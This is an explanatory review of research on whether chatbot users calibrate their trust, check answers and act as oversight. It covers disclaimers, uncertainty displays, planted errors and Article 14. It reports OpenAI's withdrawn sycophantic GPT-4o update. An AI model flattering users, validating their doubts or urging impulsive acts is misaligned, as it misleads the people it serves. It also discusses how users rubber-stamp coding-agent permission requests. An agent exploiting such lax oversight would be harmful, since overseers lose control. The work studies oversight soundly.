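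The logs partly support what people reported in the survey by Kelley and colleagues. About 72 per cent of participants opened at least one outside page, including AI tools, which is close to the 75 per cent of survey respondents who said they checked at least sometimes. But the experiment encouraged checking. Every question came with a search button, correct answers earned a small bonus, and participants knew the extension was recording them. Most people who began the experiment's survey dropped out after the introduction, which Yazan and colleagues attribute to the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. People probably check less when they are using a chatbot on their own and in a hurry.

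Participants' accounts of their checking also differed from their behaviour. When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions and 33 said they always checked. In the logs, fewer people were selective and more followed the same routine every time. The comparison is rough because the question didn't ask how often they had checked.

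Opening more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which sources conflict and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. French Guiana, for example, has more forest per person than Suriname, but it is a French territory, not a country. A participant who searched could therefore find the same mistake and take it as confirmation, so $d$ in the formula above was low. It should be higher for an invented court case, which a search of legal records would fail to find.

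Yazan and colleagues suggest checking a chatbot's answers with a second AI tool, because people who consulted other AI sources gave more correct answers. The evidence for this advice is weak. Individual participants did no better on questions where they used other AI tools more than they usually did, so the people who used them may simply have been better at the task. Using other AI tools also brought no reliable advantage in the cases where a check is needed, when the first chatbot was wrong.

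Trust helped participants when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and across the six questions the two effects roughly cancelled out. Participants whose chatbot used emojis and friendly phrases agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others did, although very few mentioned its warmth when they explained their decisions.

### Confidence in checking over six months

An experiment of about 20 minutes can't show whether people become better at checking a chatbot's answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* gives a first indication from a six-month pilot among students and staff at a German university. The pilot had 21 participants in the first round, 36 in the second and 23 in the third.

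| Share of participants | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Felt able to check a solution to a simple problem | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| To a difficult problem | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| To a complex problem | 65% | 73% | 59% |

Use nearly doubled, while confidence in checking ended lower for every kind of problem. The researchers interpret this as a "verification bottleneck", in which AI makes it easier to produce an answer than to confirm that it is right. But they ran no statistical tests, and the samples were very small. For difficult problems, the fall from 86 to 68 per cent is a change from about 18 of 21 people to 15 of 22, which could easily be chance. Some people also left between rounds and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43 to 61 per cent.

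Participants seem to have become less sure of their checking in general, but more sure of it on a task that many of them got wrong. Each round included the same four mathematical tasks, the hardest of which was to maximise a profit under several constraints. The share who said they could prove their answer to this task correct rose from 67 to 80 per cent, while the share who got it right stayed at about half. (The paper also gives 13 per cent for the last round, but its count of 11 right answers out of 23 makes 48 per cent.)

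If people had overrated their ability to check difficult answers, losing some confidence in it would make their judgment of themselves more accurate. To find out whether the ability itself declined, researchers would have to give people solutions with known errors in each round and count how many of the errors they caught.

### Students who failed more than once

Zheng, Hao and colleagues report in *Do Students Rely on AI?* that unhelpful patterns of chatbot use often persisted even after bad experiences. In autumn 2023, 182 students at a US university used ChatGPT during a 30-minute session of quiz questions in subjects such as physics and economics. The researchers classified 315 conversations, one for each question a student discussed with ChatGPT, by whether ChatGPT was right, whether its reply addressed the question, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer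 was correct.

Very few students' results support the claim of persistence. Three followed correct advice on two questions and got both wrong. Five others failed after ignoring correct advice, then failed again after following it, so they had changed their approach. At least 18 others went from a right answer to a wrong one. Wrong answers occurred in 58 per cent of conversations, so about a third of students would fail twice in a row by chance alone. Of the 182 students, 87 used ChatGPT only once. Some may have given up after a bad start, while others may not have needed more help.

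The study provides better evidence about why students failed. ChatGPT's statements were factually correct in 259 conversations, and students still gave a wrong final answer in 152 of them (59 per cent). They also gave a wrong final answer in 30 of the 56 conversations where ChatGPT was wrong (54 per cent). One student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy, received the right one, and then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using a temperature in Celsius where the formula needs kelvin. In 40 of the 152 failures, ChatGPT's reply was true but didn't address the question, sometimes because the student hadn't told it what the problem was. Another AI model did most of the labelling, and it matched human experts in just over 85 per cent of test cases, so the exact counts are uncertain. By these counts, detecting every ChatGPT error could have prevented at most 30 of the 182 wrong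 answers.

Zheng and colleagues describe students' reliance on ChatGPT as low overall, but *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a programming course, found heavy reliance. It analysed the chats and code edits of 79 students who built a to-do app with a chatbot's help. The most passive pattern, such as asking for a complete solution and pasting it in, made up 44 per cent of the interactions. Students behaved much the same whether or not they had already mastered the material, although they were best placed to judge the code when they had. In their survey answers, they described trouble working out exactly what they didn't understand and fitting the chatbot's code into their own. A student with those difficulties may know that the chatbot makes mistakes but not know where to start checking.

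## Which designs help trust stay in line with reliability?

A user who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes may still not know which of its answers to check. Designers can help her catch more errors by drawing her attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. They can also tell her which answers turned out to be correct, so that she can learn how often the tool fails. A design that only makes her warier of everything will lead her to reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

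The effect also has to last, and researchers have seldom tested whether it does. Most experiments on these designs run for a single session. Longer ones include a week-long trial with gig drivers, a month-long study of people judging news, and a three-week experiment on security warnings for phone apps.

### Disclaimers that never change

Major chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every answer, so it can't help users tell wrong answers from right ones. At best, it prompts them to check more often.

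*Always Check Important Information!*, a 2025 paper by Henestrosa and Kimmerle, casts doubt on whether telling people about AI's weaknesses makes them more sceptical of what it writes. In three experiments, people read a short text about AI and then an article on a scientific topic, supposedly written by AI alone or with human help. Henestrosa (2025), in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, reports that 284 of the 657 people recruited for the first experiment could not correctly say, straight after reading the text about AI, whether it had stressed AI's strengths, its weaknesses or neither. Among the 341 people in the final analysis, those who had read about weaknesses found the articles about as credible as those who had read about strengths.

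In the second experiment, a warning about AI's limitations made the author seem less credible when AI had supposedly worked alone, but had no clear effect on how credible the article seemed. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference, while texts about AI's strengths and texts about its limitations both raised credibility. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, likewise found no significant effect when they told some of their 508 participants that a chatbot's training data was uncertain.

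These experiments measured opinions, and lower credibility ratings would have shown better calibration only if the texts were unreliable. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a test closer to everyday use, in which every answer from a language model ended with a reminder to verify it. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The reminder reduced over-reliance in some versions of the task, but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. The researchers expected disclaimers to work best for new users and in short interactions, which would make them least useful to someone who has used the app for months.

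### How people stop noticing warnings

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that the brain forms a model of a warning the first time a person sees it and unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person pays less attention. Using brain scans and eye tracking over five working days, the researchers found that attention fell within each day and from day to day, and recovered only partly overnight.

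Vance and colleagues then ran a three-week study outside the laboratory, in which 102 students chose, installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. Students who always saw the same style of warning rejected 87 per cent of these apps at the start and 55 per cent at the end. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rejection rate fell from 87 to 76 per cent.

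The decline may also have come from students deciding that the warnings didn't matter, because the apps were harmless and ignoring a warning had no consequences. But the apps were equally harmless for the students who saw changing warnings, so familiarity with the fixed design probably explains much of the difference between the groups.

In the statistical model fitted by Vance and colleagues, the odds of heeding a fixed warning halved about every 26 warnings, compared with about every 58 for a changing one. If a chatbot shows a notice with every answer, someone who asks it five questions a day sees the notice 26 times in less than a week. She may stop noticing it sooner than the students did, because she doesn't have to respond to it.

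*The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who get used to everyday notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, although the effect is smaller when the warnings look or work differently. This suggests that a chatbot should warn people rarely, in a distinctive way, and only when an answer is likely to be wrong. To do that, it needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty.

### When uncertainty displays help

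Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and flags 15 as uncertain. If six of the flagged answers are wrong, a user who checks only those 15 can catch six errors. Checking 15 answers at random would catch 1.5 on average. But if the chatbot is just as likely to flag a right answer as a wrong one, checking the flagged answers is no better than checking at random. The flags may also do harm by making the other 85 answers look safe.

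Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. In the study, 192 US adults each answered eight hard medical questions with the model's help, and half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw words shaded according to how uncertain the model was. A control group saw only the answers.

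None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. The control group accepted about 52 per cent of the wrong answers, and the other groups accepted between 52 and 57 per cent. Shaded words made people agree with the model more often overall. People who saw the diagram opened links about 40 per cent less often than the control group and ran about a quarter fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the model's assessment of itself instead of checking independently.

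The poor results may be due to the quality of the scores, and better scores might help more. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't choose answers for the accuracy of their uncertainty scores because they wanted to reflect how such methods behave in practice. The diagram and the single score made people less sure of their own answers. This may have been an improvement, since the control group was very confident but got only about two-thirds of the questions right.

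The experiment took about 24 minutes, and participants learned little about whether they should trust the scores. Over months, a user would have to find out whether answers marked as uncertain were wrong more often, which requires learning which answers were correct.

### A week with gig drivers

Gig drivers, who choose when to work for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash, get this kind of feedback when they see what they have earned. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 drivers in four US cities a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. The estimates were averages of what other drivers in the same city had earned at those times. Drivers could use the tool on seven days within two weeks, and 33 completed all seven.

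The researchers compared four displays, all of which included hourly estimates. The ranges ran from a pessimistic figure to an optimistic one. The last column of the table gives the estimated share of drivers who kept up or increased their reliance on the tool after a day when they earned less than both its estimate and their own expectation.

| Display | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Kept relying after a disappointing day |
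|---|---|---|
| Average for the week | 3.3 | 32% |
| Average for each day | 3.6 | 60% |
| Range for the week | 4.2 | 50% |
| Range for the week, with cautious wording | 3.4 | 59% |

Ranges raised drivers' trust before they had seen any results, so the increase can't have come from the tool's accuracy. Cautious wording cancelled the increase by describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you will earn". After the week, there were no statistically reliable differences in trust between the displays.

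Drivers said their earnings roughly matched the estimate on 49 per cent of days, exceeded it on 23 per cent and fell short on 28 per cent. Early in the trial, their trust was about half a point higher when earnings matched or exceeded the estimate than when they fell short. This gap shrank each day and had closed by about the fifth day. That fits the idea that each new experience affects trust less than the last, but the gap may also have closed because some disappointed drivers dropped out.

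Reliance also depended on results. Among drivers with the same level of trust, those who had earned at least as much as the tool estimated were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it. Drivers treated only shortfalls as failures, even though a $100 estimate is equally wrong whether the driver earns $50 or $150. A tool could therefore gain their trust without being accurate, by always underestimating earnings.

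Chen and colleagues suggest that daily estimates and cautious wording kept drivers relying on the tool by giving them realistic expectations. The evidence is limited because each group had only about a dozen drivers and the researchers counted a missed survey as a loss of reliance. The trial also didn't show whether following the schedule increased earnings, so continued reliance wasn't necessarily a good result.

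In pilot interviews, two of four drivers asked for a way to compare the estimates with their actual earnings, but the tool couldn't provide one. A record of past accuracy would save drivers from keeping count themselves. If a range is supposed to cover a driver's earnings in four hours out of five, then about eight of every 40 hours she works should fall outside it. If 16 do, the range is too narrow for her. The ranges reflected all drivers in a city, so even one that was correct for the whole group might not suit a particular driver.

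An accuracy history would be harder to build for a chatbot because someone would have to grade its answers. It could still be valuable, since feedback made people respond to the assistant's record in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

### A button for checking an answer

A chatbot can also offer to check a particular answer against evidence. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

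The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was and what kind of check it offered. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a verification button before continuing, and a third group could choose whether to click it. The rest had no way to verify the answer.

A more conversational style made people trust the false information more. Liao and Sundar argue that this happened because the style weakened the belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. Yazan and colleagues found a similar effect for a chatbot with a warm style. The effect could grow with longer use, since participants in *Tailored to you* felt closer to their chatbot from session to session, but Liao and Sundar's participants had only one exchange.

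According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, trust fell among people who clicked a verification button but not among those who just saw its icon. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it. Unlike a disclaimer, the button gave them information about the specific answer they were reading.

Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the button helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. A button that made them doubt every answer would have produced the same result. People who chose to click may also have been more sceptical to begin with. In a real product, the check would have to be more reliable than the chatbot, and people might use it less once it was no longer new.

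Slowing people down can also help. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which adding friction to the review of AI-written text increased accuracy without taking significantly more time. As with the button, the benefit may shrink if users learn to click through the extra steps.

A tool that helps people check may not teach them to check by themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged alone whether some news items were real or fake, discussed those items with a chatbot and then judged new ones without help. Their accuracy was 21 per cent higher with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy had fallen by 15 per cent. The study had no comparison group without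 a chatbot, so fatigue or harder items might explain part of the decline.

### Planting errors on purpose

Many airports directly measure and train X-ray screeners' ability to detect weapons by using threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. They do this because real bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that screeners get almost no practice at finding them, and people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear.

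Some baggage-screening software plants fake images of threats in the scans that screeners check. When a screener raises the alarm, the software immediately shows whether it planted a threat. If it did, she checks the bag again without the fake image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a system that also alerts screeners when they miss a planted image. This feedback and the planted images give screeners a reason to stay alert.

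*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of data from 728 screeners at a European airport, where software had planted about 1.2 million images of threats, in 2.9 per cent of bags. Screeners' results with these images predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. The planted images therefore measured a useful skill, but the study didn't test whether seeing them improved it.

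Planted errors could show a user who notices few errors whether the tool makes few or she misses many. If she catches a share $d$ of the planted errors and notices genuine errors in a share $e$ of the tool's other answers, the tool's true error rate is about

$$1-p = \frac{e}{d}$$

If a user notices genuine errors in 2 per cent of answers but catches only one in five planted errors, the true error rate is about 10 per cent. This estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to spot as genuine ones. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the planted images to be unrealistic.

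Measuring one user this way would also take a long time. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images gave a reasonably reliable measure of one screener's performance. If errors were planted at the airport's rate, someone who asks a chatbot five questions a day would need almost two years to see 100 of them, and the chatbot would probably change several times before then.

The greater difficulty with planting errors in a chatbot's answers is safety. A screener examines the bag again before it leaves the checkpoint, but a chatbot user might act on a false drug dose or forward it to a relative before the app reveals the error. Screeners also know that their employer is testing them, while a chatbot user can switch to a competitor that doesn't deliberately give her false answers.

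Planted errors could also distort a user's trust. In the earlier example, the tool was right 90 per cent of the time, and a user who noticed one error in five and gave failures triple weight settled at a trust of 0.94. If 2.9 per cent of answers contained planted errors, and she counted each as a failure when the app revealed it, her trust would settle at about 0.87, even though the tool itself was as reliable as before.

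A company could avoid these problems by offering a separate exercise in which users know that some answers contain planted errors. Users would get feedback without the risk of acting on false information. But their scores would probably overstate how many errors they catch in everyday use, because during the exercise they would be looking for them.

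## Can ordinary users serve as a layer of oversight?

People will miss some of a tool's errors even with well-designed warnings and checks. Developers and lawmakers may still count on users as a safeguard in two ways. A user can notice that an answer is wrong before she acts on it. And when many people use a tool, the developer can learn of a fault from their complaints, even if most of them have already acted on the wrong answers.

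Users must notice errors far more often to protect themselves than to alert the developer. If only one user in 100 notices that a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the other 99 have no protection, but that one user's complaint may be enough for the developer to correct the answer for everyone. A large enough group of inattentive users can therefore be good at exposing errors even if most of its members miss them.

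### How many reports an error produces

Suppose $N$ people meet the same error, a share $d$ of them notice it, and a share $r$ of those who notice report it. The expected number of reports is

$$\text{reports} = N \times d \times r$$

If 1 per cent of the people who meet an error notice it, and 1 per cent of those report it, an error that reaches a million people produces about 100 reports. If it reaches only 200 people, there is a 98 per cent chance that nobody reports it. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a developer may quickly hear about a mistake in a popular recipe and never hear about one in an obscure tax rule.

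Even for a common error, the warning comes late. With these percentages, about 10,000 people encounter the error for each report, and 9,900 of them notice nothing wrong.

The reports also have to stand out from other complaints. If a company gets 10,000 unrelated complaints a day, the total typically varies by about 100 from day to day by chance, so 100 extra complaints won't be obvious unless someone sorts them by subject. Sorting is fairly easy for a navigation app, where 100 drivers might complain about the same closed road. It is harder for a chatbot, because people ask the same thing in different words and get different answers.

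### Why large numbers don't cure shared blind spots

User reports can reveal an error only if at least some people recognise it. Suppose a tool makes 100 different errors, a million people meet each one, and 1 per cent of those who notice an error report it. If 1 per cent of people notice each error, the developer gets about 100 reports of each. But if everyone notices one error and nobody notices the other 99, the developer gets about 10,000 reports of that one and none of the rest. The average detection rate is 1 per cent in both cases, but in the second, more users would only produce more reports of the same error.

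People share blind spots partly because they judge answers by the same cues. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake a polished style for reliability, and language models tend to write fluently and confidently even when wrong. Checking may not help if everyone checks in the same place. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants could find the chatbot's mistake repeated in their search results.

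A pharmacist might recognise a wrong dose that thousands of other users miss, but she is less likely to ask about the dose because she already knows the answer. So the number of complaints about an error depends heavily on how easy it is to see, and may be a poor measure of the harm it does.

### Looking for problems and not finding them

Developers could ask users to look for faults instead of waiting for them to come across one. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how well 254 people in the US could do this. In 551 conversations with a chatbot, participants tried to provoke problematic or unfair responses and flagged any they found. Most probed subjects related to their everyday use, but they often failed to find the problems they expected.

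Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy on average, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who trusted it more at the start were also less likely to flag anything. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated a few trick questions as a personal audit and concluded the chatbot was reliable if it passed. They tended to look for blatant faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and could miss subtler ones, such as implicit social bias.

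Passing such an audit is weak evidence of reliability. Participants had about two conversations each. If a chatbot shows a bias in one in 20 conversations, and a user recognises it half the time, she has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing in two conversations. A chatbot without the bias would pass every time, so the test hardly distinguishes between the two chatbots.

The higher ratings may have been reasonable, since someone who expected the chatbot to fail constantly could think better of it after finding only one fault. But the results suggest that asking untrained users to test a chatbot could give the developer few useful reports while making the users less wary. Professional red teams, groups of experts who try to make a system fail, search more systematically.

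### The flattering version of ChatGPT

User feedback can also make a tool worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A person with a poor business plan may give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises it and discover only a year later that the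 praise was undeserved.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, although none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to these users than to its experts' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

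OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April 2025, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the withdrawal to users' complaints.

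Users' ratings helped to cause ChatGPT's flattery and to get the update approved, and users' complaints then helped to expose the problem within three days. One likely reason is that users rate one reply at a time, while flattery becomes tiresome over many. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The flattery was also easy to recognise. A model that flattered people a little less might have earned the same good ratings without provoking complaints.

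### Experienced users of coding agents

People might become better at stopping errors as they gain experience with a tool. Coding agents, which write software and take actions such as running commands and deleting files, are well suited to studying this because they record what users approve and when users step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise its agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default.

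Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company suggests experienced users may also have become better at judging when to intervene. If the agent has improved, giving it more freedom can be good calibration. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4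 to 3.3 per session.

The increase in interruptions does not show that experienced users catch more errors. Only 32 per cent of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, while 17 per cent happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The analysis included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day.

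Interruptions are also only a small part of supervision. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, but they objected to or corrected its work after about 46 per cent of prompts. However, a correction after the agent has finished comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

In an experiment reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic directly tested whether people stop dangerous actions. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

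This is strong evidence that people often approve requests without reading them, but it may exaggerate the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. People who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check to replace manual approval, which gave it a reason to emphasise how poorly people did.

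In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. They may be saving their attention for the plans, where an objection makes more difference. The 97 per cent figure alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between how developers review code and how they approve an agent's actions. They surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

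The developers' answers offer some support for selective supervision. In the survey, 21 per cent said they often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36 per cent who often let it use the internet or connected tools without such review. But developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm said they approved six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

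Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents tended to review actions less carefully. Of these developers, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't aware of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The developers reported all of this on one occasion, so the results cannot show how any of them changed.

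### Drivers of partly automated cars

Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar supervisory job, with more at stake. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo with such a system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks. Cameras recorded how often the drivers ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or did other distracting things on major highways.

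| Share of driving time spent distracted | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. This looks like growing complacency, but the figures come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for little more than half an hour. The increase in group A's overall distraction could be due to chance.

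The groups are also hard to compare. Volvo updated the cars' software between groups, the researchers' training for group C emphasised the system's benefits rather than its limitations, and group C drove much more. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may explain why group C was so distracted from the start.

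Some drivers learn to satisfy a system that monitors their attention without paying more attention. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), published by IIHS, a US road safety institute, describes 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for the first time. When a sensor didn't detect their hands on the steering wheel, the car displayed a reminder, then more urgent warnings if they didn't respond. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64 per cent as drivers learned to respond in time. Yet in the seconds around a reminder, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before.

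A longer study provides evidence for both selective supervision and complacency. In the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023), 30 people new to partly automated cars drove them for six to eight weeks. They used the automation more than 70 per cent of the time, but less when driving was demanding, which suggests selective supervision. Over the weeks, they also triggered more warnings and became more willing to use the system without watching it closely, which suggests complacency. They did more unrelated things at the wheel too, but this increase did not clearly depend on whether the automation was on, so they may simply have become comfortable in an unfamiliar car.

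### Telling selective supervision from complacency

These studies mostly measured how much users supervised. To tell whether experienced users have become selective or complacent, researchers need to know what they checked and what they missed.

| User | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| New user | 500 | 10 of 20 |
| Experienced, selective | 100 | 16 of 20 |
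| Experienced, complacent | 100 | 2 of 20 |

Both experienced users review a tenth of the actions, so they would look identical in a log of approvals. But the selective user reviews eight times as many harmful actions as the complacent user, who does no better than if she had picked actions at random. The selective user also reviews more harmful actions than the new user, who puts in five times the effort.

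Researchers could distinguish selectivity from complacency by planting fake requests with different levels of risk, as in Anthropic's experiment, and testing the same people on their own projects for months. If users become selective, they should approve more of the harmless requests without reading them but keep refusing the dangerous ones. If they become complacent, they will refuse fewer dangerous ones too. Researchers would also have to include people who had stopped using the agent, in case the careful ones had left. For cars, the equivalent would be to record how much drivers watch the road just before situations that the automation can't handle.

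Anthropic's testers faced a danger that the researchers had planted, and the results suggest that the testers became complacent. But this happened over a single session, not over months of experience.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

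High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring, as well as AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for the regulated products from 2 August 2028, the law firm Paul Weiss explains in *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

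Most people who use a chatbot are not overseers in this sense. Someone who asks for a recipe or help with an essay is not normally using a high-risk system, and nobody has assigned her to supervise it. A bank employee whose job is to review an AI system's credit decisions could be an overseer, but the loan applicant is not. The law therefore doesn't require a chatbot company to make ordinary users capable of catching errors in the way Article 14 describes.

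It is difficult to establish whether oversight works, even when people are assigned to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle requirements for human oversight. A company can show that it told employees about automation bias, but the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that awareness alone may not change what they do. Measuring how many planted errors the employees catch would be more informative.

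### Where users help and where they don't

The best argument for relying on users is that they know things the tool's developers don't. A user knows what she meant to ask for, which of her children has an allergy and whether the street outside is closed. The software developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. An automatic check might detect a risky command, but it would have more difficulty determining what the developer wanted.

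Users also meet situations that testers haven't thought of, because millions of people using a tool for their own purposes try far more things than any test team could. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery, and the company acknowledges that real-world use helps it find subtle problems.

The case against relying on users is that they protect each other badly from errors they can't recognise, and they complain only after some of them have encountered the error. Supervision is also tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63 per cent of developers found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. Most people who use a chatbot for advice have less training in supervision than these developers, and no equivalent of running the code to see whether it works.

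A weak check by users can still help if it is added to other checks. Suppose a developer's automatic check lets through 10 of every 100 harmful actions and users stop 14 per cent of those, about the same share as Anthropic's testers. Then 8.6 get through instead of 10. But if the developer relies on users and relaxes its own check so that it lets through 12, about 10.3 will get past both checks, more than the original check would let through without users' help. The benefit would also be smaller if the harmful actions that the automatic check misses are the hardest for people to recognise.

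Users' complaints help most when a developer uses them to improve its own checks. After withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before future releases and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good. Such a test can catch the fault if it recurs, without relying on users to notice it.
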